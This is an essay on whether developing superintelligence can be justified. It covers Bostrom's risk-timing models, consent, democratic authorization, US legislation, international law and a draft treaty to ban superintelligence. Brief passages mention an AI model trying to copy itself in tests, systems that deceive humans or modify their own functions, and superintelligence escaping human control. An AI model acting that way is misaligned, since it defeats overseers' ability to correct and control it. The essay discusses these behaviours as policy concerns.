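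AI development would have trouble passing this test at the moment. An engineer in San Francisco who helps build a superintelligence exposes a farmer in Malawi to a risk of death, and she poses no comparable risk to him. He also gets a large salary. To make the exchange fair, the farmer would need a benefit worth the risk to her, such as a malaria treatment that reaches her village. Making the world richer on average would not be enough.

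This test is more demanding than it looks, but she could still lose out under it. Somebody has to judge what is to her advantage, and may get it wrong if nobody asks her. She might care more about keeping her village's way of life than about living to a hundred and fifty.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Wong reports a similar idea in political theory, that institutions are legitimate only if they can justify their decisions to the people they affect. The contractualist test doesn't give anyone a veto, because an objection must be reasonable in light of other people's objections to the alternatives. But it protects each person more than adding up harms and benefits would, because contractualists usually compare people one at a time,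 so a million people's small pleasures cannot outweigh one person's agony.

The result depends heavily on when contractualists compare people's objections. Suppose a town of a million people lets delivery vans use its streets. Each resident saves an hour a week and has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being killed by a van. Before the year begins, the vans are worth the risk to every resident. At the end of the year, one resident is dead and the others have gained only some spare time. If contractualists judge the vans by what people could expect beforehand, nobody has a strong objection. If they judge by how things turn out, the dead resident's objection is far stronger than anyone else's wish to save an hour, and the town has to ban the vans, along with most other traffic.

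Most people would allow the vans, which is a reason to judge risks beforehand. But this method can be too permissive. If the town knew that the vans would kill a particular woman on Friday, it would surely keep them off her street. It seems odd that the town would be allowed to let her die as long as it avoided finding out who she was.

The two ways of judging differ more in the case of extinction. When a van kills someone, the other residents still get their parcels. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left whose gain could justify anyone's loss. A defender of the gamble therefore has to show that, judged beforehand, it is good for each person, which depends on what would happen to that person without superintelligence.

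### The cost of not building

Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die within about a century. A commenter on the aggression post argues that death is forced on people and that opposing a technology that could end it is itself aggression against those who want to live. The post's author replies that people often accept some suffering for other values. He opposes total surveillance, for example, though it would probably reduce murder. He also thinks specialized AI, such as programs that predict protein folding, could provide many of the benefits more safely.

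Killing people is different from failing to save them. A passer-by who stays on the shore while a man drowns has not killed him. But a government that bans superintelligence does more than fail to save people, because it also stops others from trying. It may have good reason to. If a rescuer could reach the man only by blowing up a dam above a village, the police should stop him, even though the man will drown. So the dying have a complaint against a ban, but the strength of that complaint depends on how much danger developing superintelligence would create for everyone else.

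Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out how much danger would be worth accepting. Häggström describes him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, so his conclusion surprised many people who knew his work. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but without it she has only months to live. About 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

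His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

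(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

He then adds the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how long people would live after a success:

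| Life expectancy after success | Acceptable risk if life is as good as now | Acceptable risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

In Bostrom's later models, developers can delay launch while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is longest when research makes fairly slow but useful progress. Waiting helps little if there is almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. The best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

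Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, and so does aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom expects researchers to learn a lot about safety once they can study an actual AGI, so under many sets of assumptions he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly organized pause could do more harm than good.

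One of his variations supports the other side. If scientists were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% without AGI, he says, waiting 50 years for it would harm people less than waiting ten years does now. The case for hurrying therefore depends on having no other good way to keep people alive, which supporters of specialized AI dispute.

### A year's delay

A simplified calculation shows why current deaths matter so much to this argument. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 60 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. If a successful superintelligence would end all these deaths immediately, a year's delay would allow 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Each percentage point by which the delay reduced the risk of extinction would save 80 million lives on average. Counting only lives, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces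 that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Now suppose a five-year delay leads to 300 million deaths. If it reduced the risk from 20% to 10%, it would save an expected 800 million lives and be well worth it. If the risk were only 2%, removing it completely would save an expected 160 million, fewer than the delay would lose. The risk reduction needed to justify a delay is slightly smaller when some risk remains at launch, because some of the people who died while waiting would have died from the launch anyway. With a remaining risk of 20%, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points.

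The calculation leaves out a great deal. Superintelligence would not end all deaths immediately, because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. If it prevented only half of deaths, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only half as much to be worthwhile. Superintelligence might also protect people from other catastrophes, which would strengthen the case for hurrying. The calculation gives equal weight to the deaths of a ninety-year-old and a baby, and it does not measure whether the survivors would live well or under a dictatorship.

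It also ignores future generations. If people delay superintelligence, some of those now alive will die, but their grandchildren can still benefit from it, whereas extinction would leave no grandchildren. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to consider timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk too, but left that for future work that might never get done. He also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

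This warning may not be enough. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complains that Bostrom should have stated his most important assumptions at the start and explained how much the conclusion depends on them. Bostrom's remark about surgery, for example, reads like a plain statement about the world, though it holds only if one counts the interests of living people alone.

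Another critic points out that Bostrom's simplest model doesn't distinguish a risk to everyone from the certain death of most people. If a machine killed 97 of every hundred people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, the survivors would have 4,200 years between them, whereas the original hundred could have expected 4,000. Under this model, using the machine is therefore the better choice, though almost anyone would call it mass murder. The 97 victims could reasonably object. In Bostrom's gamble, each person has a chance of surviving, so a contractualist who judges risks beforehand could treat the two cases differently.

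However, the gamble is more attractive to some people than to others. Suppose superintelligence would add only 20 years to everyone's life, with no change in its quality. A twenty-year-old with 60 years left would gain on average only if the risk of extinction were below 25%, while an eighty-year-old with eight years left would gain at any risk below about 71%. At a risk of 50%, launching would be a reasonable gamble only for the eighty-year-old. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

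Developers may also weigh the risks differently from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, presumably because they give less weight to future generations. A developer could therefore sincerely think a gamble is worth risking his own life, along with everyone else's, even though it is bad for humanity.

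### A surgeon asks the patient

The surgery analogy has an obvious weakness, because a heart surgeon needs the patient's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how informed consent replaced an older medical ethos that often assumed "doctor knows best". A developer who launched superintelligence because it would raise people's life expectancy would return to that ethos and would resemble the stranger in the aggression post who corrects someone's eyesight by force.

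In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts that people have the preferences built into Bostrom's models. He expects that ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that they would not name even 1%. He has no survey to support this, and a cancer patient might well answer differently. A defender of Bostrom could say that people are confused about their own interests, but that would be paternalism. Häggström doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people much longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

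Bostrom's defenders could reply that surgeons operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die if they wait. But surgeons have to ask patients who are awake, and most people are able to say whether they consent to the risks of AI. The decision is also not usually so urgent. If a year's delay would cut the risk by more than a percentage point, as it might if safety research is going well, there is time to ask people, and the delay would save lives anyway.

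The analogy also fails in a way that is a problem for both sides. An ordinary patient decides about her own heart, but superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion people. If the surgeon goes ahead because the eighty-year-old agrees, he also operates on the twenty-year-old who refused. If he stops because of that refusal, the eighty-year-old goes without a treatment she wanted and may die waiting. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he calls "a bit much", and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

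## The case for letting the public decide

Countries raise taxes, build motorways and go to war with the support of a majority rather than the consent of everyone. Some people want to treat powerful AI the same way. They think developers may impose its effects on people who never agreed to them if, and only if, the public has authorized it.

### Why the losers should accept the result

Suppose the town beside the proposed power station holds a vote, and 60% of residents approve the station. The other 40% will have to live next to it even though they opposed it. Being outnumbered doesn't give them enough reason to accept this, since a majority could also vote to rob a minority. Defenders of collective authorization therefore attach conditions to it.

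The residents need an equal say. If the company's owner has one vote like everyone else, the 40 can see the result as a fair way to settle a disagreement about a town they all share. They could not see it that way if the owner had decided for them, even if he had reached the same decision.

They also need public reasons, reasons that people with different interests and beliefs could all take seriously, such as cheaper heating for the town rather than a profit for the mayor's brother. This condition requires honesty about the facts. If a company kept quiet about tests in which an AI model tried to copy itself, a vote to release the model would show little about what people were willing to accept.

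Some rights should hold even against a majority vote. A majority may put a power station near the home of the opposing campaign's leader, but it may not take away his house to punish him. The hardest case for AI is the right not to be killed, which presumably rules out only risks above some level. The majority can't simply choose that level, because the right is supposed to protect people from the majority.

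Finally, the 40 need a real chance to reverse the decision. They can campaign, win the next election and close the station, but winning an election would not let them shut down a superintelligence that had escaped human control. A ban is easier to undo because parliament can repeal it the next year, though repeal would come too late for anyone who had died in the meantime of a disease that superintelligence could have cured.

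### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle supports giving the vote to the townspeople, because they would live with the station, but it goes too far if taken literally. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The principle is more plausible for decisions that no one has a right to make alone. Taking a serious risk with everyone's life is surely one of these, unlike choosing a husband or opening a bakery.

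Another problem is that who is affected by a decision may depend on which way it goes. People in a village downwind may have to breathe the station's smoke if the town approves it, but they won't be affected if the town rejects it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposes including everyone whom any option might affect. For superintelligence, this means everyone on Earth, including billions of people who could not vote in an American referendum.

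In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. Lazar is a philosopher, and Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They complain that public debate has focused on guardrails and neglected whether people want AGI. They argue that the people are sovereign in a democracy, and that a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life AGI would change. Like Samuel, they point out that societies have held back human cloning.

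Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" to let a few companies pursue AGI on their own. The lack of a public vote doesn't seem enough to justify this claim, because the public didn't vote on smartphones either. But they also give a reason to treat AGI differently. If it were better than people at writing and enforcing rules, schools, workplaces and government agencies would be tempted to give it those jobs, and later to let it choose their goals too. People might keep the formal power to overrule it, but Lazar and Pascal think, based on decades of experience with automation, that human supervisors fail to use such powers. Even if a country voted for AGI, its citizens' votes could therefore have little influence a generation later.

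This is only a prediction, and a parliament might keep control of the decisions it cared about most. But if Lazar and Pascal are right, a vote to build AGI would be a bit like a vote to abolish elections, because no one, including the people who voted for it, would have a chance to reverse it.

### Whether to build it

Letting the public decide could mean giving it control over whether anyone builds powerful AI, how fast developers proceed and under what safeguards, or what values the finished systems follow. These are very different powers, since people who choose a system's values may have no say in whether it is built.

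The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the Pope's adviser on AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

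The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge how dangerous superintelligence would be and the public to judge whether to accept the danger. But the statement doesn't specify what counts as buy-in. A poll, a referendum and a vote in Congress could produce three different results, and "strong" might mean 55% or 80%. It is clearer that the ban would stay in place if opinion were divided, for example if 40% wanted superintelligence, 40% opposed it and the rest were unsure. In the United States today, developers would be free to continue despite the same division.

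US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The sponsors' descriptions of superintelligence differ. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. An AI system only as good as skilled people at most work would fall under the summary's wording but perhaps not under the press release's. Both descriptions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

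The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted these characteristics, because existing chatbots can already deceive people to some extent.

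On 2 December 2026 Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, though only the president can formally do that. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*. If the bill passed, the United States would have made a collective decision against superintelligence. Congress has not voted on it, so its failure to pass so far does not amount to a collective decision in favour.

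### How fast, and under what safeguards

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it. The public would control these decisions only indirectly, by electing the Congress that would set up the department. The department's officials would judge the systems with advice from scientists. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement.

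TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that OpenAI's proposed limits on AI's intelligence would rise over time, whereas Sanders would never allow superintelligence. Voting on OpenAI's limits would therefore also let the public choose how quickly to approach superintelligence, but the public would need a separate vote to reject it altogether.

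The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the public much less. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. The accord sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will develop standards among themselves.

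Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The promised audits could make AI safer, but they are meant to check that the technology works as intended, and the companies decide what it is intended to do. If a company abandoned its promises, people harmed by its systems could not use the accord against it, and voters would have no rule to enforce.

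Local votes on data centres come closer to a public decision. In the November midterms, voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data-centre development, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Sanders called this "an unmistakable message". The votes may well slow AI companies down, but they did not settle whether anyone should develop superintelligence. They were about buildings, and a company that cannot build in one county can often build in the next.

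### What values the systems follow

Some AI companies write documents, often called constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a citizens' council on AI constitutions. Such a council might consider what a chatbot should do when a sixteen-year-old asks for help hiding an illness from her parents. Reasonable people disagree about this, and engineers have no special expertise in it.

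A council's power would depend on what happened when the company disagreed with it. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya et al., 2024) ranks such arrangements by how much of a decision an organization has handed over to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the organization decides alone. Above that, it asks for the public's advice but can ignore it, and at higher levels the public's decisions are binding.

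A company could rank high for one decision and low for another. For example, it might let a citizens' council write its chatbot's whole constitution but decide alone whether to train a model ten times as capable. The council would then have power over how the chatbot talks with the sixteen-year-old, but no say in the risk to her life.

### Amodei and Lovely

This difference is central to a dispute between Dario Amodei and the journalist Garrison Lovely. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In November, Axios reported that executives at other companies objected to a view they described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, and that his essays constantly call for legitimate democratic processes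 to govern AI.

Lovely answered in his newsletter, Obsolete, that any legitimate process would start with the decision whether to build the technology, and that Amodei "has made that decision for the rest of us". He asked Amodei whether the American public, or any other, would vote to build a machine that can do everyone's work. Amodei had not replied when Lovely published the exchange.

Lovely thinks Amodei treats public control as something for later. In a February podcast, Amodei said that representative governments might have input into the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. He told CBS that he could imagine joint governance by a group of democratic governments, which would take years to arrange. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive in 2027, so if he is right about both timelines, it could arrive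 before the public has a say.

Amodei could reply that legislatures are slow, and that he has good reason not to hand everything to one government, which could abuse the technology as a company could. He could add that Congress is free to stop him. It is, but its inaction is weak evidence that the public approves. Lazar and Pascal describe societies as making this choice "passively, by default".

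Lovely's argument has weak points too. People might well vote for AGI if they expected it to cure cancer, though he is confident that no public would. He also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. But governments built the real weapons in secret, without asking voters, so public ownership of Anthropic would not guarantee public control. And Amodei has decided only that Anthropic will try to build powerful AI. The public can still stop companies from finishing, even though it didn't get to decide before they started.

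### New procedures or old ones

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He thinks wider participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. He also thinks it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice, and creates moral blind spots of its own. Finally, he does not think it is the right response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

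A citizens' panel that meets on ten Tuesday evenings suits a retired lawyer better than a nurse who works nights. The organizers can choose members by lot, pay them and provide childcare, but this takes money, and a country could not afford to do it for every AI product. A panel could also duplicate existing public control. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, lending laws already apply, and an elected legislature can change them.

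Himmelreich proposes making existing agencies and executive bodies more democratic, so his objections count much more against a citizens' council than against the Sanders–Casar bill, which relies on Congress and a government department. He was also writing before ChatGPT was released. The claim that AI needs no special authorization from the public is much more plausible for a bank's loan software than for a system that might kill everyone.

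### Majorities and minorities

Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries that majorities will use democracy to force their way of life on everyone else. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but they probably won't get their mosque, because most of their neighbours think it would lead people to hell.

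Masley thinks some opponents of AI are behaving like the Catholics in this town. If a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and a quarter don't care, he doesn't think the half who hate it should be able to ban it. A reader replies that many people who want to ban fast food would see nothing undemocratic about doing so, which may be true but doesn't show that they would be right to ban it.

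He also opposes putting the values of AI models to a vote. He says a model that matched the views of the median American would give uncertain answers about evolution, and one that matched the average person in the world would repeat many prejudices against minorities. This is a good reason not to let a majority write every chatbot's answers, but a weaker objection to a citizens' council that sets a few limits, such as what chatbots may say to children, and leaves companies free to differ on everything else.

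Masley accepts some public control of AI. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and that they may demand action against catastrophic risks from AI and against the concentration of power. People who dislike the mosque can stay out of it, which they cannot do with a pandemic. His objection therefore does little to weaken the argument for a public decision on superintelligence.

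Data centres are a harder case. Masley believes they impose no more on their neighbours than ordinary industry. If he is right, some of the measures voters passed in November may resemble the vote against the mosque. But if a data centre would raise its neighbours' electricity bills or keep them awake, a vote on it is more like the vote on the power station.

### Uninformed voters

Most voters know little about how AI works, and a ballot on superintelligence would require them to judge dangers that even experts disagree about. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that 10,001 people vote independently. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A large vote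 therefore magnifies a small tendency towards either truth or error. If everyone gets their opinion from the same advertisement, the votes aren't independent, and the majority may be little more likely to be right than a single voter.

Voters don't have to answer the technical questions to decide whether developing powerful AI is worth the risk. A patient who can't read a scan can still decide whether getting rid of her back pain is worth a 2% risk of death, if her doctor tells her the risk. Scientists could likewise estimate the chance of a catastrophe and let the public decide whether to accept it. If the scientists' estimates ranged from one in a thousand to one in four, voters would need to know that too, and might reasonably choose to wait.

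Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they aren't neutral, because they stand to make a lot of money from them. And an engineer can know how to train a model without knowing how much risk a farmer in Malawi should bear.

### Who writes the question

A public decision means little if the companies control it. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because whoever asks for input also chooses what people can comment on. They expect that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, financial interests will determine its agenda whatever its legal structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

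Google had a similar experience with outside advice. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, spent two years helping to set up an ethics board with nine independent members. In an interview that Masley quotes, he says the board had no legal power to block a technology and depended on the company for information. The board collapsed within a week of its announcement, after a campaign against one of its members.

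Companies could also capture a binding vote by influencing the question. Imagine an electorate with the following preferences:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ban superintelligence | Develop it slowly | Develop it fast |
| 35% | Develop it slowly | Develop it fast | Ban superintelligence |
| 25% | Develop it fast | Develop it slowly | Ban superintelligence |

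If the ballot offers only a ban on superintelligence or fast development, fast development wins by 60 to 40. But 75% of voters prefer slow development to fast, and 60% prefer it to a ban. A company that wanted fast development could therefore get it by keeping the slow option off the ballot, without persuading anyone or miscounting votes.

Some countries reduce this problem by letting citizens put questions on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. Lazar and Pascal suggest a publicly funded alternative to private AI research, which would give governments expertise independent of the companies. Neither measure would stop companies from spending heavily on campaigns and lobbying. But a company would still have to persuade enough voters to win, which it doesn't have to do when it decides alone.

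### What a 60–40 vote gives the 40

Suppose a country met all the conditions and voted by 60 to 40 percent to allow superintelligence. The losing 40 percent would have had an equal vote and would know the reasons for the decision. They would keep their basic rights, including the right to go on opposing it. If they persuaded eleven in every hundred voters to switch sides, they would win the next vote by 51 to 49. They would have a weaker complaint against the developer, which would no longer be acting on its own authority, but they could still blame the voters and the government.

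The vote would not make the losing 40% of voters any safer. If the chance of extinction was 2% before the vote, they would still face 2% after it. They could not opt out, and they would get no compensation unless the law provided it. The result would not prove that the majority was right or mean that the minority had consented. If only two thirds of the electorate had voted, the winning 60% of voters would be just 40% of the electorate. The minority's chance to win the next vote would be useless if the superintelligence had already escaped control.

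A 60–40 vote for a ban would disappoint a different group of people, perhaps including the eighty-year-old who would have accepted a large risk for a chance of living longer. The ban could deny her a treatment that would have saved her life, though it wouldn't expose her to any new danger from AI. She could campaign to repeal the ban, but she might die before the next election.

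## Deciding for people in other countries

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Even if every American voted to allow superintelligence, the other 96% of humanity would have had no part in the decision. A joint decision by the United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development, would cover only about a fifth of the people at risk.

People in other countries would have a stronger complaint than the 40% who lose a national vote. An outvoted American had an equal say and can campaign to change the result, while a farmer in Malawi never had a vote and can't help elect a different Congress.

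### Who votes on who votes

Suppose everyone in the town beside the proposed power station votes, and they approve it by 30,000 to 20,000. The village downwind has 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 oppose the station and 2,000 support it. If they vote too, the station loses by 38,000 to 32,000. Another vote can't settle whether the villagers should be included, because somebody would first have to decide whether they could take part in that one. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who set it out in 1983, argued that democratic procedures cannot solve it, because they all need a group of voters to start with.

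The all-affected principle would give the villagers a vote. A rival principle gives a say only to the people a law binds. Under it, Congress owes a vote to Americans, whom it can fine and imprison, but not to the farmer in Malawi. This fits ordinary lawmaking quite well. American interest rates affect Malawi, yet few people think Malawians should help set them. The rival principle is much less plausible for superintelligence, which could kill the farmer even though no American law applies to her.

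Countries inherited their borders from old wars and treaties, and hardly anyone voted on them. This matters less when a law mostly affects people inside the border.

### What international law requires

International law limits what a state may allow on its territory, though it gives foreigners no vote. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington state. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held that no state has the right to permit serious damage of this kind in another country. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has since recognized that all states have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders.

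That duty covers what private companies do, so the US government could not excuse itself by pointing out that OpenAI is a business. But the duty requires a state only to take care, not to guarantee safety, so a state that properly regulates a chemical plant has not broken the law if the plant explodes.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote more detailed rules in 2001. They cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is how many people would describe building superintelligence. A state should assess such a risk, notify the countries it threatens and consult them. If they can't agree, the state may still go ahead with the activity after taking their interests into account. States have never turned these rules into a treaty, and lawyers disagree about how many of them are binding. The rules also apply only to physical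 consequences. They could cover an AI-designed virus that spreads abroad, but not a foreign translator's lost income or a neighbour's defeat in a border dispute.

Another argument rests on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that protects the right to life. The United States ratified it in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the covenant said that a state's duties extend to people abroad if its activities directly and foreseeably threaten their lives. The committee's interpretations do not bind states, and the United States has long denied that the covenant applies outside US territory.

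Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the duty to protect life, it requires states to regulate AI even though experts disagree about the probability of extinction.

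Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. A government could also accept the principle and claim that safety tests satisfy it. Existing rules would not settle the dispute. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the first binding treaty on AI risks, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address extinction. Even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that states must regulate AI, which a government could do without asking people in other countries for their consent.

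Enforcement is the weakest part. The ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but both countries can veto them. Malawi could respond to a breach with its own sanctions, but these would have little effect on either country.

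### Nuclear tests in the Pacific

Governments have exposed foreigners to a dangerous technology before. In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to leave temporarily so that the United States could test nuclear weapons for the good of mankind. They agreed, but President Truman had already approved the site. Their descendants still cannot safely live there.

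On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout landed on the people of Rongelap, another atoll, and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died six months later. Smaller amounts of fallout from the nuclear powers' tests reached almost everyone on Earth.

The Marshallese petitioned the UN that April to stop the tests. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt, and Japanese campaigners collected more than thirty million signatures. The United States went on testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958. It governed the islands on the UN's behalf, so the state that exposed the islanders to fallout was also responsible for representing them.

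The 1963 test ban did much more than the petition to make the air safer for the Marshallese, though they took no part in negotiating it. Partly because of public alarm about fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground. France and China did not join, and China's last atmospheric test was in 1980.

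Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its nuclear tests in French Polynesia. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while it considered the case. France did not appear and kept testing. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, and in 1974 the court ruled by nine votes to six that this promise was binding and left nothing to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. The case may have added to the pressure on France, but it did not establish that a state needs its neighbours' permission for such tests.

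The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests offers only limited hope as a precedent. The nuclear powers agreed to protect outsiders without giving them a vote, but only after hundreds of explosions had shown the effects of fallout. The first disaster from superintelligence might leave no chance for a later agreement. Other countries could also detect an atmospheric test from far away, whereas a secret AI training run releases no fallout for them to detect.

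### A ban led by two countries

A treaty could forbid superintelligence before anyone built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and describe it as one way to carry out the ban that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

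The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

Additional training of existing models would have a stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using today's AI, but DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train another like it in the same way.

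Countries would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would check how the declared chips were used, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for hidden ones.

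The draft also restricts research, which is harder to defend than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a permitted training run could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and home computers might eventually become dangerous. Without research limits, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller machines.

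Every country could join, but the United States and China would initially run the agreement through an Executive Council. Both countries would have to approve the council's decisions, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in writing, so an American inspector could stop an otherwise permitted run in Brazil. Brazil could propose an amendment, but the council could ignore it. The council could admit new members if both countries agreed.

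The two countries' vetoes also create a problem for enforcement. A surprise inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own site. Each could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious.

A country could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. But it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a country that tried to build superintelligence after leaving or without ever having joined.

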